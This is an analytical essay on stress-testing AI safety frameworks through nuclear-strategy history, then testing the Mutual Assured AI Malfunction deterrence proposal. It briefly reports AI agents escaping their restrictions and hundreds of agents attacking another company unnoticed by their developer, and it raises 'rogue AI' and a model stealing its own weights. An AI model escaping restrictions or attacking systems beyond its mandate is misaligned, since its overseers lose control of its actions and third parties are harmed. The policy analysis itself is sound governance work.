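A stress test starts with a written list of the assumptions the framework depends on, including those that seem too obvious to mention. Many nuclear strategists repeated Brodie's conclusion that the bomb would deter aggression but forgot his condition that enough of the force had to survive an attack. AI developers can already use a safety case for this, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power regulators ask for something similar, which puts the burden of proof on the operator.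 The need to make such an argument led Anthropic to switch on its ASL-3 safeguards when it could no longer make a convincing case that the biological risk was low. But a company can also drop the requirement, as Anthropic did with its threshold for models that could do an entry-level researcher's work.

The next step is to name an observation that would contradict each assumption. Strategic Air Command's intelligence staff could keep believing that missiles were hidden in monasteries because they didn't count any photograph of an empty field as evidence against it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) does better, with five tests of whether AI is an ordinary technological revolution or a break with the past. One is whether simple scaling trends keep predicting model performance, and another is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight.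 These are the right kind of test, but they need numbers and dates. For example, Anthropic says that AI has helped to double its speed of progress, with people still supervising, and two honest readers could score that differently on the self-improvement test.

The evidence has to suit the assumption being tested. Planners could learn little from a small explosion in Nevada about fallout from a bomb thousands of times larger, and no explosion could show whether a government would keep to limits in a nuclear war. Assumptions about what people will do should be tested with games, and several now exist about AI. *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (Axios, 2025) describes one in which players acting as companies tend to stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally, and governments that think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military force.

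RAND's exercises were set in the aftermath of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. This finding is useful because it identifies the assumption behind the advice. It is harder to find an AI exercise that changed a decision as plainly as Eligible Receiver, which helped persuade the Pentagon to set up a command to defend its networks.

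Outsiders also need the data to test a framework. RAND's strategists never tested their conclusions against the possibility that the Soviet missile force was tiny, partly because they could no longer see the national estimates. The closest current practice to giving outsiders this access is external review of AI companies' risk reports. METR examined Anthropic's evidence on the AI research threshold before the company declared that the threshold had been met. But Anthropic cited its own rate of progress and its expectations as reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the review made a difference.

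Governments get less. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes a US order of June 2026 that asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the federal centre for AI standards has a budget of about $10 million. Dario Amodei called for more outside observers in September, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026).

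Giving inspectors access can expose secrets, which Daley illustrates with the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev offered three, since every inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests. Records of how a company uses its chips could similarly reveal its methods, and Daley argues that better tools for analysing those records would expose more secrets as well as catch more cheating.

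Someone also has to be responsible for revising the framework by a fixed date. The Air Force kept flying armed bombers for seven years after Goldsboro, and nobody had said in advance what kind of accident would stop the flights. An incident report can trigger the revision, if it arrives promptly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of how their 2025 book had aged, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) note that OpenAI's agents began escaping their restrictions in May, but the company did not say so until late July, and the worst details came out in August. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, links the disclosures to a House bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" and a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders to halt development. Both are proposals, though, and OpenAI's own first response in July was to patch the fault and restart within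 days.

OpenAI's case also shows why a framework should say who takes over if the responsible team is disbanded. In August the company said it could no longer rule out that a model had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for a group that campaigns against superintelligence, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI then dismantled the team that judged such thresholds. The company may have moved the work elsewhere, but an outsider could not tell where from the framework.

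Finally, a stress test should record dissent and forecasts. The Army and Navy made the best predictions of Soviet missile numbers, and historians know this only because the agencies kept the dissenting figures. Several people now publish dated AI forecasts, and Yudkowsky and colleagues deserve some credit for revisiting their own book after a year, although authors tend to judge their own work leniently. There is little sign that public forecasts have changed a company's decision. Anthropic's private forecasts have, since the November declaration rested partly on what the company expected from future models, but nobody outside the company can score those forecasts.

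### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A proposal from March 2025 is a good case to try the procedure on, because it takes its name and some of its reasoning from nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper starts from the possibility that one country alone will develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. That country might then invent weapons that no rival could resist, and perhaps even disable a rival's nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour, so they would rather sabotage the project than wait for it to succeed.

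To stop a rival's bid for AI dominance, a state could begin with covert tampering, move up to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. If each side knows the other can do this, neither should expect its own bid to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. They also recommend ways to make it safer, such as agreeing on thresholds, allowing inspections and not fortifying data centres in ways that would alarm a rival.

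Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with seven features that made MAD work. They find that MAIM lacks four of them (clear red lines, visible attacks, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules) and that the other three are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAD is the wrong standard. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes, so it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja are right about attribution, since sabotage can stop a project even if the victim never learns who did it. But if the two arrangements work so differently, the long peace between nuclear powers is not evidence that MAIM would be stable, and MAIM needs to be tested separately.

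| Assumption | What it supports | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals will detect a dangerous project in time | They can act before it succeeds | A major advance that foreign governments learn of only afterwards |
| Both sides know which projects cross the line | Developers can avoid provoking an attack | Experts with inside access who disagree about whether a project has crossed it |
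| Sabotage works reliably | Racing ahead looks futile | A developer that loses large data centres and soon carries on elsewhere |
| Both sides can control escalation | Sabotage is safer than letting a rival win | A limited attack on a strategic programme that grows into a war |

#### Detection

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that AI hardware is hard to hide, because leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings so large and hot that putting them underground is difficult. They also think security at most AI companies is lax enough for foreign spies to get in. Corona could show that a silo existed, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what is running inside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal suggests. In July 2026 OpenAI did not know that hundreds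 of its agents were attacking another company, and a foreign intelligence service would normally know less than the developer.

Rivals could also see a danger that isn't there. Biddle recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A mistaken report about a secret AI project could set off a similar response, and few people would be able to correct it.

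Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. That is fair, since governments would spy on each other's AI projects anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to improve visibility, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats visibility as something governments can increase. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the plan to obtain those inspections by threatening sabotage is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see them.

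#### Thresholds

Hendrycks proposes a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. Critics answer that a developer can hand over a little more of the work each month, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. MIRI adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do and keep improving models after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the change from automated research to superintelligence would probably take months or years, which leaves time to act, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly where that line lies.

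The comparison is weaker than it looks. No country has blacked out the United States, but a rival with no current use for a blackout would have refrained anyway. Everyone would also notice a national blackout, whereas research automation increases gradually and is harder to detect. Even with access to Anthropic's private figures, METR's staff could not say for certain whether AI had doubled the company's speed of progress, and Beijing would have to guess from much less information. This is the weakest of the four assumptions, but also the one that talks between governments could most easily strengthen.

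#### Sabotage

Iranian strikes have since provided a partial test. In early March 2026, drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third facility in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Cloud companies spread their machines over several sites in a region so that one site can take over if another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three groups of data centres in the Emirates at once, which defeated the standard backup plans. Repairs would take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

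So a country with drones can put data centres out of action for a long time. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, and an attacker trying to erase a lead of that size may need to cause only a few months' delay. But the Gulf sites were few and close to Iran, whereas an American developer could move its work among many sites, most of them thousands of miles from any enemy.

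Subtler methods look less reliable. MIRI says Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the two sides usually sabotage each other and both carry on more slowly. Even cutting off the electricity may not work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that on-site generators or batteries had kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. It also concluded that American officials could not legally cut the power to a dangerous system in the United States fast enough.

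Rough arithmetic shows why reliability matters so much. Suppose a rival has to notice the project, recognise it as dangerous, decide to attack and then disable it, with a 70 per cent chance of managing each step. Sabotage would then succeed about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴), and racing ahead would be worth the gamble unless losing the project hurt more than three times as much as winning helped. At 90 per cent for each step, sabotage succeeds about 66 per cent of the time, and racing is still worthwhile if the prize is worth more than about twice the loss. According to the proposal, the prize is world domination and the loss is some expensive buildings and time.

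A threat to the project alone therefore may not deter a determined government. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND similarly argue that a country loses the same thing whether it gives up its project to avoid sabotage or has it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful against a government that races regardless, because that government must spend heavily on protection, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. This is reasonable, but it is a more modest claim than saying the threat deters.

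#### Escalation

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer risking American domination to attempting sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree beforehand on a ladder of increasingly severe steps, each serving as a warning before the next. NATO had a ladder of this kind, and in the war game Proud Prophet, each American step meant as a warning brought a Soviet reply and then further escalation.

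A better test comes from Hendrycks and Khoja's own example. In September 2025 they compared MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, which had by then gone from Stuxnet to the bombing of three nuclear sites. In February 2026 the United States began bombing Iran again, and Iran hit back across the region, including at the Amazon data centres. The war had other causes as well, and defenders of MAIM can point out that Iran had not built a bomb when the war began, more than fifteen years after Stuxnet. Preventive sabotage seems to have delayed an Iranian bomb, but the conflict did not stay limited, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

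RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory and reaches a similarly mixed result. In its simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. The possibility of sudden "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. These findings support the claim that states will be tempted to sabotage each other, but undermine the hope that the result would be calm.

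#### What to change

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better chips and algorithms are likely to make MAIM temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that it is likely to be temporary. They want MAIM to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until governments can verify an agreement.

MIRI would move the red line back to something easier to monitor, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accept that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Two of Rehman's co-authors, Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, have proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Mueller's paper with David Frelinger, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026),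 argues for making the American AI industry more resilient to attack, which conflicts directly with MAIM because MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable. The RAND study of bomber bases supports Mueller's argument, since an exposed force invited attack, but the comparison is limited because a bomber force could deter without threatening to take over the world.

MAIM does less well on the last steps of the procedure. It is a proposal by private authors, so nobody is obliged to revise it. Hendrycks and Khoja answered their critics by name within seven months, a better response than critics of most doctrines have received. But their reply doesn't say what would change their minds, and it would be hard to refute. They could count a rival's restraint as evidence that MAIM works and continued racing as evidence that the rival is dangerous. A dated forecast would help, for instance that by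 the end of 2028 Washington or Beijing will publicly name a kind of AI project it would sabotage.

### Limits of the procedure

Evidence about AI risk goes out of date, some of it faster than the rest. By the time Anthropic's biology trial produced results, more powerful models had superseded the ones it tested. Hatz suspects that even the most relevant historical analogy may change faster than researchers can study it. A drone will do much the same damage to a data centre in three years' time, but a finding about how one model behaves under pressure may not apply to its successor. A framework should therefore list each result with the model it came from and a date for repeating the test.

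A warning can also prompt the action that makes it wrong, as Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear powers may have done. If *Superintelligence Strategy* alarmed governments and they agreed to slow down, its warning of sabotage would look mistaken. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating what will happen by a certain date if governments do nothing. If governments act, the forecast no longer applies and does not count as an error. This condition protects honest forecasters, but others could use it to excuse a bad forecast.

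The most serious limit on learning from the nuclear record is that people survived every error in it and could study what went wrong. Some AI theorists expect a failure that nobody survives to study, perhaps without any warning that people would recognise. People cannot wait for evidence from such a failure before testing a framework. They can look for smaller versions of it, as METR did in the Hugging Face case, but a small failure may differ from a large one in the way that matters most.

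When an assumption can't be tested, it helps to choose a policy that does tolerably well whether or not the assumption is true. RAND's refuelling bases were such a policy, because the case for them did not depend on the size of the Soviet stockpile. Protecting model weights from theft comes close, since it is useful whether the danger is a rival state, a criminal or the model itself. A pause in AI development is harder to justify this way, because it would give up a great deal if the danger turned out to be small.
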